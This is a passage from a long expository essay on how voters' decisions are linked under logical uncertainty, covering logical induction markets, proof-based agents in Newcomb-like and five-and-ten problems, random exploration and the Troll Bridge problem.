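The links also change as we compute more. Suppose A and B have two bits in common and we find that one of them is 1. The link then falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It falls to 0 once we also know the other shared bit, because the programs have no unfinished work in common. A voter with a faster computer or more patience may therefore have weaker links to the same people. But the link between exact copies stays at 1 until we know what they return, because they share all the remaining work.

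For an election, we also need to know how the other voters are linked to one another. In the contest where Kang has 50,220 certain votes and Kodos has 50,833, our voter runs program A. Another 700 Kang supporters each run a program like B, with private bits that represent whatever they don't share with her.

If all 700 share the same one bit with her, we should expect 437.5 of them to vote if she votes and 262.5 if she doesn't. Despite this difference of 175 votes, her decision has almost no bearing on who wins, because Kang needs 613 of the 700 in addition to her, and only about 525 vote even when the shared bit is 1. If they all share the same two bits with her and she votes, there is a 1/2 chance that both shared bits are 1 and all 700 vote. If she abstains, at most about 350 of them vote. Kang's chance of winning is then 1/2 if she votes and practically zero if she doesn't. Doubling the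 link strength therefore doubles the expected number of extra votes, but it raises the difference in Kang's chance of winning from almost nothing to one half.

### Reasoners who don't know every consequence

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow us to give those bits a probability of 1/2. One of its laws is that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. If the 87,653rd digit of π is even, that is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

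The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the law should apply only to implications that a person has established. Until she has shown that X implies Y, she may think X more probable than Y. This permits a probability of 1/2 for the digit, but also 1/100. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't tell her what probabilities to assign before she finds the proof.

Daniel Garber took up logical uncertainty in 1983 to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades before Einstein that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. Under the usual rule, an observation that everyone already accepts can't raise a theory's probability, but physicists took the orbit as strong support for general relativity. Garber proposed that the support came from learning a logical fact, that the theory implies the orbit. He gave statements of the form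 "X implies Y" their own probabilities, and required anyone certain of both X and "X implies Y" to be certain of Y. In the same way, a voter can assign a probability to the statement that a neighbour's reasons lead to voting, even if she already knows all the reasons.

In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed requiring consistency only within a limited set of statements, which a reasoner can enlarge as she thinks further. The calculation for A and B works in much the same way. We applied the ordinary laws strictly within the possible combinations of a few bits and ignored everything else that arithmetic implies about the digits of π.

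None of these proposals explains where the probabilities should come from, and having one for each program isn't enough. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) describes an agent, Anne, who is 60% sure that one program will do its job whenever a certain condition holds, and 60% sure that another will do its job whenever a different condition holds. A third program runs whichever of the two suits the conditions. Without further information, Anne should be no more than 20% sure that the third program will produce one of the intended results. She can count on a result if both of her beliefs are true, but the probability that both are true could be as low as 20%. Similarly, if A and B each have a probability of 1/2 of returning 1, the probability that both do could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

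### A market in unproved statements

*Logical Induction* offers a standard for judging such probabilities and explains it by analogy with a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so if "program A returns 1" trades at 50 cents, the reasoner thinks it 50% likely. A slow process publishes theorems over time. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

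The traders in this market are programs. Each day they read the price history and place orders, using computing time that grows at most polynomially, such as n² or n³ steps on day n. At any point we can value a trader's holdings in every way compatible with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these valuations rise without limit but never fall below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

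Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute prices of this kind. Each day it combines a growing collection of traders into one, then searches for prices at which the combined trader could gain almost nothing. The search works because the traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could buy a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would be stable.

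The prices come to reflect relations between computations that nobody has finished. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general, and the prices of the three possible results on some input add up to $1.20. A trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out $1 when the program finishes. If such opportunities kept appearing, she could exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the three prices must approach a total of $1, even while the answer is unknown. Similarly, if an error in a helper program always means that the main program returns 0, "the main program returns 0" will eventually cost at least as much as "the helper program has an error". Where traders can find no usable pattern, the price settles at the long-run frequency. For example, a share in the statement that a remote digit of π is a 7 will cost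 about 10 cents.

For the shared-bits example, imagine an endless series of program pairs, each built like A and B with two bits in common but using new digits of π. A returns 1 in half of the pairs, and both programs return 1 in three eighths of them. If no trader can pick out pairs in which these frequencies differ, the price of "A returns 1" approaches 50 cents and the price of "both return 1" approaches 37.5 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives 3/4, the probability that B returns 1 given that A does. Traders' bets on the results are enough to produce this probability, so nobody has to work out which bits the programs share.

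A good forecaster can look poorly calibrated when many of the computations she predicts depend on a single hidden fact. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of statements in which one digit of π settles the first statement, another digit settles the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. She may then see a billion statements in a row turn out true, followed by a far longer run of false ones. Her probabilities were reasonable for each statement alone, but they didn't capture that all the statements in a block are true or false together. The decisions of a large group of voters who all rely on the same argument would be linked in the same way.

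### How long the guarantees take

All these results are about the long run. For any level of accuracy, there is a day after which the prices are that accurate for the pattern in question, but the results don't limit how late that day is. We could set every price to zero on day 23 and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion.

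A voter needs early conditional probabilities, and these can be absurd. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the market on day 17 gives probability 0.12 to two statements both being true but only 0.01 to one of those statements. Dividing the first by the second gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. Their definition caps this at 100%, which still isn't a sensible forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues also have no guarantee that probabilities are reasonable when they are conditional on a statement that turns out to be provably false, and one of the voter's two assumptions about her own choice will be provably false.

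No program can compute how long the market will take to bring the price of each provable statement close to $1. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable statement and every price below $1, a deadline by which the market would have passed that price for good. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the statement is provable, the search would eventually find a proof. Otherwise its price would settle below $1, so it would still be below some higher price after the deadline for passing it. This is impossible, because no program can decide in general which statements are provable.

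The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it doesn't prioritise a question that somebody needs answered by polling day. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can fully carry out but which has inspired useful statistical methods.

A voter's conditional forecasts are also hard to judge because only one of the two will ever be checked against a result. Two people who disagree about the strength of a link may therefore never find out who was right. One suggestion on LessWrong is to compare their forecasting methods instead, by testing them on other computations whose results become known. They could also put the traders behind both methods into a single market. This assumes that a method that did well on the other computations will also do well on the link in question.

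Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how hard it would be to get final, fully consistent answers straight away. They examine a well-known framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, another could pick out exactly the true statements of arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved to be impossible. Mercier and colleagues then build a weaker framework based on what is provable instead of what is true. Its probabilities can be defined, but it still doesn't yield any that a program could compute. A logical inductor avoids this problem by revising its prices indefinitely. A program can compute its prices for any given day, though not the limit they approach.

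The all-knowing reasoner of step 2 needs less than this, because she only has to know how a finite number of people will decide. If every deliberation ends, someone with enough time could run them all. In practice, this takes too much computation for a real voter, so she remains uncertain.

Other recent work considers agents who have to predict one another. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a general-purpose predictor belongs to the class of things it can predict. An election has the same circular structure when voters try to forecast other voters who are also forecasting. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate only if they find a certain proof within a fixed budget. It suggests using logical induction to assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search is still running. A voter could in principle use the same method to assign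 a probability to a certain stranger's voting.

### Are ordinary statistics enough?

A pollster might reply that a voter doesn't need logical uncertainty, because most of our ignorance about real voters is empirical. We don't know who is ill, who has a car or who has quarrelled with a canvasser, let alone what algorithm anyone's brain is running. We are never in a position where we know all the facts and only have to do the computing. And the model with an unknown turnout rate produced a link of 0.0016 between strangers from a forecast error of 2 points alone.

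Much of this is right. An evidential theorist wants to know how much her choice should change her forecast, and the source of the dependence doesn't matter for that purpose. Logical induction also falls back on statistics when there is a long record of similar cases and no better pattern to use, as with the digits of π. It doesn't require the two kinds of uncertainty to be kept apart either, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same market could take in observations, such as webcam output, alongside theorems. A voter who wants a single figure for the total dependence should start from turnout data.

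But the statistical account doesn't explain why any dependence remains when the facts are known. When two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, we know their code and inputs, but their choices are still perfectly correlated until we find out what they are. The pollster could reply that identical programs have always behaved identically, which is a statistical regularity of a kind. That reply is less convincing for programs with two bits in common, where we arrived at 3/4 by examining how they work, without having seen either run.

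The pollster's account also doesn't fit the voter's own choice well. She already knows most of her own inputs, including her health, her opinions and the distance to the polling station. If she is still undecided, much of her uncertainty is about how her deliberation will end, which she can't learn from a survey.

Statistics also can't separate the variance by source, as a logical theorist needs to. Suppose two towns of 100,000 people have identical turnout records and the same forecast, that half of the people will vote, with an error of 2 percentage points. In one town the error comes from an unnoticed mild infection that makes people less inclined to go out. In the other, everyone has received the same long argument about whether the election matters, and nobody has finished thinking it through. In both towns the formula gives a link of 0.0016 and 160 extra voters if our voter goes to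 the polls. As with the cat parasite, an evidential theorist on the usual reading counts all 160 in either town, while a logical theorist counts none of them in the town with the infection. In the other town she may count all 160, provided that people are working through the argument in the same way as she is.

More information would distinguish the two towns. If a laboratory published the infection rate, the dependence in the first town would disappear. No medical result would remove it in the second town, where it would last until somebody worked out the argument's conclusion. A real electorate mixes the two cases in unknown proportions. If the two sources of error are independent, a logical theorist with the 2-point forecast can conclude only that between 0 and 160 extra voters depend on her decision, and past turnout figures alone can't narrow that range.

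## Assuming one's own output by proof

If the other voters were computer programs with readable code, a logical theorist could find out which votes depend on her decision by proving what follows from it. Two LessWrong posts describe a program that chooses this way. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) gives the algorithm, and Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains in what sense the program controls anything.

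The agent and the world are both constant programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and world() returns the resulting payoff. The agent has the code of both programs.

1. It goes through all proofs in ordinary arithmetic up to some maximum length.
2. It keeps every theorem of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u".
3. It finds the theorem with the largest u and returns the a in that theorem.

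Nesov argues that the agent can control what world() returns, even though the code of world() already fixes the result, because the agent doesn't know what that result is. The agent usually can't work out in advance whether "agent() returns 1" is true, but it can settle the question by returning 1. This also settles everything that follows from the statement, including facts about world(). Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent exerts it through any fact that follows from its output, wherever that fact may be.

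### Finding the dependence

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short program, in which 1 means taking only the closed box and 2 means taking both:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program runs agent() twice, first for the alien's prediction and then for the choice. The proofs that returning 1 pays $1,000,000 and that returning 2 pays $1,000 are a few lines each and don't depend on how agent() works. The agent finds them, compares the payoffs and returns 1.

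One of Nesov's readers asked why the agent needs proofs when it could replace agent() with 1 wherever it appears, run the program, do the same with 2, and pick the better result. Nesov answered with a second version of the problem, world2(), in which the alien predicts by running a different program, agent2(), which always returns the same number as agent() but may have very different code. Suppose both return 1. If we replace only agent() with 2, agent2() still returns 1, the closed box still holds the million, and taking both boxes appears to pay $1,001,000. A proof avoids this error because "agent() returns 2" and the theorem that the two programs return the same number together imply that agent2() returns 2 and the payoff is $1,000.

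A third version, world3(action), receives the agent's choice as an explicit input and still uses agent2() for the prediction. Once we feed the output of agent() into it, world3() is the same program as world2(). Nesov included it because the explicit input makes it easy to treat the choice as the only thing that depends on the agent. He recommends removing such inputs and working out every dependence from the code. In a reply on Slepnev's post, he described an extreme case where the code of agent() appears nowhere in the world and the agent controls the payoff only through programs that it can prove equivalent to itself.

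A proof about the payoff accounts for the copies of the agent's algorithm without anyone having to locate them. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as an advantage over causal diagrams. To draw a diagram with one node for the algorithm, we would first have to recognise every copy, including those in unfamiliar programming languages.

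A causal theorist can accept all these theorems and still take both boxes. She thinks the explicit input of world3() correctly marks the only thing the act causes, and the prediction isn't part of it. The programs don't refute her, because she and Nesov agree about what they return, but they do show that a machine can follow the acausal recommendation using only ordinary logic.

### A vote of five programs

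Suppose five programs vote on a motion that needs three yes votes to pass. One of them is agent(). Another, agent2(), is a translation of agent() into a different programming language. We can prove that a translation returns the same answer as the original by checking it instruction by instruction, without finding out what the answer is. A third, agent3(), carries out the same search as agent() but stores its proofs in a different format. Each of the last two programs consists of a single instruction to vote no. The agent gains 10 if the motion passes and loses 1 by voting yes.

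The proof for a yes vote has four steps.

1. Assume that agent() returns "yes".
2. Since agent2() and agent3() return whatever agent() returns, they also return "yes".
3. The other two programs return "no".
4. The motion passes by three votes to two, and the agent's payoff is 10 − 1 = 9.

If we assume instead that agent() returns "no", the same theorems imply that all five programs vote no, so the motion fails and the payoff is 0. The agent therefore compares two conditionals, "if yes, then 9" and "if no, then 0", and votes yes.

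Changing the agent's ballot alone gives different results, which depend on where we hold the votes of agent2() and agent3().

| Votes of agent2() and agent3() | If the agent votes yes | If the agent votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Held at no | Fails 1–4, payoff −1 | Fails 0–5, payoff 0 |
| Held at yes | Passes 3–2, payoff 9 | Fails 2–3, payoff 0 |
| Inferred from the agent's vote | Passes 3–2, payoff 9 | Fails 0–5, payoff 0 |

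A causal reasoner needs a probability, q, that the other two vote yes. Voting yes is worth 10q − 1 to it, so it votes yes if q is above 10%. If all three linked programs reason causally and start with q at 5%, they all vote no, and the low expectation turns out to be correct. If they start at 50%, they all vote yes and the motion passes. Causal reasoners can therefore pass the motion, but whether they do depends on an estimate that must come from somewhere else. The proof-based agent needs no such estimate, because it derives the other two votes from the assumption about its own.

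### Reasoning from a false premise

The agent votes yes, so the premise of "if agent() returns no, then world() returns 0" is false. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion (it is "vacuously true"), so "if agent() returns no, then world() returns a million" is also true. This happens in every such decision, because the agent returns only one of its options. If the agent proved the second conditional, it would vote no and get nothing.

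Slepnev explains by contradiction why this doesn't happen. To exploit the falsity of the premise, the agent would have to prove that it doesn't return "no". In a few more lines it could then prove that returning "no" pays a million, or any other sum. Since it acts on the largest payoff it finds, it would return "no", and the theorem that it doesn't would be false. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, the agent can't find a proof that it doesn't return "no". Nor can it prove two different payoffs for one action, since together they would imply that it doesn't take that action.

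We can therefore trust the conditional that the agent acts on, because acting on it makes the premise true, and the conclusion then follows. The other conditional is harder to interpret. One of Slepnev's readers pointed out that nothing in the argument shows what world() would have returned if the agent had chosen differently. In his view, the question has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the agent found a certain proof. In the vote of five programs, the 0 for voting no looks sensible because its proof uses only the voting rule and the matching outputs, and would be just as good if the agent did vote no.

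### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's explanation assumes that the agent searches up to its limit and that the limit leaves room for the few extra lines. An agent that stops at the first payoff it can prove for each action loses this protection, and its own reasoning can then lead it to choose the worse of two options.

How this happens depends on a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Suppose we can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof. Löb showed that the statement then does have a proof. Slepnev's earlier post *AI cooperation in practice* illustrates the theorem with a puzzle. A program searches an enormous number of proofs, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. Either answer looks consistent, but the program returns 1. We can see from the code that it returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it does, and a version of Löb's theorem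 for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

In *UDT with Known Search Order* (UDT is updateless decision theory), Benson-Tilsen (2014) applies the theorem to an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible.

1. Suppose that "the agent takes the $5" has a proof.
2. Then "the agent doesn't take the $10" has a proof too, and so does the vacuous conditional "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".
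3. Suppose that the agent comes across this conditional before the natural one, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10". It stops there and records $0 for that action.
4. For the other action it records $5, which follows from the rules of the game.
5. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
6. So if "the agent takes the $5" has a proof, it is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own code. By Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

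Every theorem here is true. The agent does get $5, and the conditional about the $10 is true because the agent never takes the $10. The argument depends on step 3, which requires the agent to know enough about the order of its own search. Benson-Tilsen notes that this can't hold for both actions, because the agent could then prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

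In the vote of five programs, the agent might first find a proof of "if agent() returns yes, then world() returns −1". It would then compare −1 with 0 and vote no. The two equivalent programs would also vote no, and the motion would fail. The conditional would be vacuously true because agent() would not return yes.

Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, builds a program of this kind. His agent acts on any valid proof that an action is best, and a second program gives it a valid proof that taking 5 is best when 10 is available. He then describes how the same thing could happen without a malicious second program. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof has to include that calculation, which makes it longer than the spurious proof, which doesn't. An agent designed to start with the actions likely to have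 short proofs, a sensible rule, may then choose wrongly. If the calculation leads to a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the 5 for the same bad reason, although 5 is then the correct choice.

### Taking any action that one proves one won't take

Nesov's repair adds a step before the agent looks for payoffs. For each action, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it can, it takes the action immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this "playing chicken with the universe" and proves that it works in Newcomb's problem.

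In the five-and-ten problem, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" has a simple proof from the rules of the game. Suppose "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" also had a proof. Together, the two would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The new rule would then make the agent take it, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So the spurious conditional has no proof, and the agent finds only the natural payoffs and takes the $10 without ever triggering the rule in its first step.

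To apply the rule fully, the agent must be able to tell whether a statement has a proof of any length. No program can do this in general, so Slepnev gives his agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes a version that doesn't need one. If the natural proofs and a spurious proof for the same action are all at most L lines long, combining a natural proof with the spurious one gives a proof, only slightly longer than 2L lines, that the agent doesn't take the action. The agent therefore only has to apply the rule to proofs up to that length. For example, if the natural proofs in the vote of five programs take 200 lines each, the agent has to check proofs of up to slightly more than 400 lines. The designer has to know L beforehand, and one reader pointed out that raising the number of proofs the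 agent checks could change its code enough to raise L as well.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because it makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also thinks it unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. However, he proves that an agent in one simple model needs a similar rule. The agent goes through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, asks an oracle whether each is provable, and records the first that is. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 if it tries a payoff of 5 first for that action and 0 first for the other. Only starting with the highest possible payoff for every action guarantees the best result in every case. This has much the same effect as Nesov's rule, because any action the agent could prove it won't take would appear to have the maximum payoff.

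Soares and Fallenstein use an agent that searches in this order. They show that it is reliable about its own actions but not about other programs' actions. Suppose another program can choose high, medium or low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and its code always returns "low". When asked which action would be best for that program, the method first looks for one that provably pays 3. If it considers medium before high, it recommends medium, because the program provably doesn't choose medium, which makes "if medium, then 3" vacuously true. Playing chicken can't help, because the program under study doesn't respond to proofs about itself. A voter who used the method to ask what would happen if a committed abstainer voted could get any answer.

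Some odd conditionals arise without a proof that the agent avoids an action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which option 2 pays 5, while option 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent chooses option 1 only if arithmetic proves that option 1 pays 10. Almost all mathematicians believe arithmetic is consistent, so option 1 looks better. But if arithmetic proved that option 1 pays 10, it would also prove that the agent chooses option 1, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent takes the 5. In the same way, we can prove that if the agent chooses option 1, arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. Nesov's rule doesn't apply, because arithmetic can't prove that the agent avoids option 1. The conditional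 is a theorem, but it seems a poor guide to what option 1 would have paid.

### Why proof does not reach real voters

A voter using this method would have to prove who wins if she votes and who wins if she stays at home. Suppose, very generously, that she has a complete description of her neighbour's brain and of everything that affects it. She could prove "if I vote, he votes" by showing that his decision always matches hers, as agent2() always matches agent(). She could instead work out his decision by simulating him. She would then get the same answer whether she assumed that she votes or that she stays at home, so the link between them would be 0.

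Nesov (2012) discusses a similar case, in which a powerful agent faces a weak predictor in Newcomb's problem. The agent can calculate the prediction, finds that it is the same whether it assumes it takes one box or both, and takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so the closed box is empty. Nesov suggests that the agent should deliberately avoid calculating the prediction, but remain able to infer what it is on the assumption that it takes one box. In the comments, he proposes that gaining control over an event may consist of making it unpredictable by itself but predictable given one's own action. He left the formal proof as an open problem.

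Most links between people are partial, and proof can't capture them. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. His link strength is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but neither "if I cooperate, he cooperates" nor "if I cooperate, he defects" is a theorem. The same is true of two programs that share two of their three bits, until someone calculates the digits of π the bits depend on.

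The problem gets worse with a whole electorate. When the 700 other Kang supporters all share the same two bits with our voter, Kang's chance of winning is one half if she votes, so she can't prove either result. If she abstains, he almost certainly loses, but she can't prove that either, because the private bits of all 700 could conceivably come out in favour of voting. Slepnev's 2011 agent gives up when it can't prove a payoff for every action. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe falls back on the first action in alphabetical order, so it would choose "abstain" over "vote".

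Proof can link programs that aren't equivalent. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) constructed programs that read each other's code and can cooperate even when the code differs. But these programs are designed to look for proofs about each other. Voters can't read one another's reasoning, or even most of their own, and they differ in what they stand to gain. Slepnev said in a discussion of his 2011 post that he had no approach to games in which the players' payoffs differ.

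A reader of Nesov's 2010 post had already said that the most pressing question was what to do when a world is too complicated to prove things about in a reasonable time. He supposed the answer would be "a proof system for uncertain proofs".

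## Assuming one's own output with probabilities

A voter who can't prove what would follow from her voting can still try to assign probabilities to the outcomes. Decision theorists have two main methods for this. In conditioning, she treats "my algorithm returns 'vote'" as evidence and updates her other beliefs on it. In intervention, she models which facts depend on which, changes her algorithm's output in the model, and recalculates only what depends on that output. The two methods give the same answer about exact copies of her, but can give very different answers about people who merely have something in common with her.

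### Conditioning on one's own output

To condition, she needs a joint distribution over her own output and the other votes. The chance that a neighbour votes, given that she does, is

P(he votes, given that I vote) = P(we both vote) / P(I vote)

The same calculation gave 3/4 for the programs that share two of their three bits. The formula works the same way when "I vote" is a logical fact, which she could in principle work out from her own code. So the two probabilities can be the prices of a logical inductor, the market in unproved statements that Garrabrant and colleagues designed.

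The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the formula on the condition that the probability in the denominator isn't zero. We have already seen that an all-knowing reasoner violates this condition. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, shows that perfect rationality is enough to violate it. His agent compares the expected utilities given options A and B and finds that A's is higher. A perfectly rational agent has no chance of choosing the worse option, so the probability of B is zero. But then the expected utility given B, which the agent has just used in the comparison, is undefined. Pruss considers the reply that real people always have some chance of choosing B by mistake, but says it doesn't entirely satisfy him.

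One objection is that the formula then describes only people who have made a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. If this agent learned that it had taken the best option, it would pay a large sum to be reset. The best option may therefore look worse than the inferior one, even though nothing is wrong with the option itself.

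The same thing can happen to a voter without any damage. Suppose she could end up at the polls in two ways. She might decide to go after thinking it over, in which case her neighbour, who thinks in much the same way, has a 70% chance of going too. Or a friend might drag her along, which is no evidence about the neighbour and leaves him with his ordinary chance of 45%. If d is the probability that she goes deliberately and e the probability that her friend drags her, then

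P(he votes, given that I vote) = (0.70d + 0.45e) / (d + e)

While she is undecided, d might be 49% and e 1%, and the formula gives 69.5%. Later, when she is nearly sure that she will stay at home, d has dropped to 0.01%. Her friend is just as persuasive, so e is still 1%, and the formula now gives 45.2%. The two of them reason as similarly as before, but conditioning on her vote no longer reflects this similarity.

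### Random exploration

The usual remedy for options of probability zero is to have the agent sometimes take each option. It can explore by choosing at random in some small fraction ε of its decisions and learning from the results. Alternatively, it can take any action whose probability it estimates to be below ε. This is a probabilistic version of Nesov's rule of taking any action that one proves one won't take.

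Decision theories built on logical induction need such a remedy even in the five-and-ten problem. Every day, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by looking up the expected payoff of each option in a logical inductor. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional bets, which are refunded if their condition doesn't come true, to hold the expected payoff of taking the $5 at $5 and that of taking the $10 at $0. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5 and gets its stake on the $10 back, so it can do the same the next day.

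This can go on forever while the prices still meet the criterion for a logical inductor, because nobody can profit from correcting a price that no event will test. In the same way, a habitual abstainer could keep believing that her side would lose if she voted. The problem disappears if the market gives probability 1 to everything already proved, since the payoffs follow from the rules of the game. This solution doesn't help a voter, because an election's result doesn't follow from its rules.

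Exploration also removes the trap. The agent occasionally takes the $10 at random, the trader loses money each time, and the agent learns to take the $10 on nearly all days. But a random choice could be disastrous for an agent that makes many dangerous decisions. The more important drawback here is that the agent can choose an action either because it looked best or because the random rule picked it, and these two cases may be linked to other people's choices quite differently.

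Suppose a predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, and the agent's payoff is

amount taken + $100 × P(the agent takes the $5)

where P is the probability the predictor gives before the agent acts. With exploration at 1%, an agent in the habit of taking the $5 gets $5 + $99 = $104 on a normal day. An agent in the habit of taking the $10 gets $10 + $1 = $11. The first habit is far better, but exploration teaches the second. The predictor can't foresee a random choice, so P is the same on a given day whichever way the choice falls, and the $10 always turns out to be worth $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and ends up with $11.

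The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the agent's random defections benefit it because the opponent doesn't predict them. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and cooperation ends.

A voter who explores is running a randomised experiment on herself. If she tossed a coin before every election to decide whether to vote, and recorded whether her neighbour voted, she would find no difference between heads and tails, however similarly the two of them reason when she decides without the coin. Experimenters randomise to remove this kind of connection between choices. Exploration thus makes her evidential estimate well defined by turning it into a causal one.

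Decision theories built on logical induction also have trouble with facts the agent has already learned. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent sees it before choosing between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 if a predictor that hasn't seen the bit expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that takes the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 gets $5 half the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. But an agent that reasons from the bit it has seen gains nothing by taking the $5 after a 0, and after a 1 it is no longer choosing what to do about a 0, so it takes the $10 either way and averages $10.

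An agent with an ordinary prior could go back to the probabilities it had before it saw the bit and use them to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early prices can be absurd and its later prices already reflect what it has worked out.

### Conditioning on the impossible

Christiano (2018) defends evidential decision theory in *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible*. He acknowledges that his earlier case for the theory left out one important argument for causal decision theory, which is that an evidential theorist may have to condition on something that can't happen.

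An evidential theorist can answer that a person who is still deliberating isn't in this position. Such a person should give both options a substantial probability, and the formula then mostly describes deliberate choices, as it did when it gave 69.5%. The formula fails only when she is nearly certain what she will do, and by then she has more or less decided. This answer seems right for someone who faces a decision once and starts with an open mind. It helps less if a mistaken estimate has made her confident that she will abstain, since she can't use the formula to find the mistake.

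Another answer is to take a limit. Give each option a small probability, calculate the conditional forecast, and see what it approaches as the probability shrinks to zero. We find the slope of a curve at a point in much the same way, which avoids dividing zero by zero. But the limit depends on how the probability shrinks. The chance that the neighbour votes approaches 70% if the friend's interference becomes negligible faster than deliberate voting does, and 45% if deliberate voting becomes negligible faster. To get 70%, the theorist has to specify that she is imagining a deliberate vote, because her original probabilities don't determine this.

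### The Troll Bridge problem

*Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat in which an agent rejects a good option even though it has a rule for any option with probability zero. The agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying put. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

The agent gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. If crossing has probability zero, it crosses, and if staying has probability zero, it stays. Otherwise it chooses the option with the higher expected utility and stays if the two tie. The troll counts the rule for probability zero as a bad reason to cross. The agent can then reason as follows.

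1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent accepts the proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
4. It must have crossed because crossing had probability zero, so the troll blows up the bridge.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one.
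6. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The agent finds it and stays where it is.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. The agent would give up the 10 even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion. It is certain that there will be an explosion if it crosses, when it could sensibly have thought that there was only a very small chance its logic was unsound and that crossing was worth the gamble.

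Experience doesn't solve the problem if the agent explores at random and the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross. An agent built on logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, but it stops once it finds the proof. An agent that learns only from rewards and never proves anything can also do badly, because every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. But it will cross if its initial expectations are high enough, so its failure isn't inevitable.

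One reader thought the agent's argument was sane, because the agent would have to be unsound to cross, and an unsound agent shouldn't be on that bridge. Someone replied by comparing the decision to a move in chess. A player considering an unusual move shouldn't reject it on the grounds that she would have to be mad to play it and that a mad player's later moves would be terrible, since her reasoning might then be circular and she might avoid the move only because she avoids it. A lifelong abstainer would make the same mistake if she thought that voting would show she had lost her judgement, and that she would then probably spoil the ballot.

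*Troll Bridge* compares the case to the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. The cat parasite has the same structure. In all these cases the agent treats its own action as evidence of something bad that the action didn't cause. A method that separates "what would happen if I crossed" from "what I should believe on learning that I crossed" could avoid the conclusion, but we would then have to explain where its answers about crossing come from.

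### Intervening on a computation

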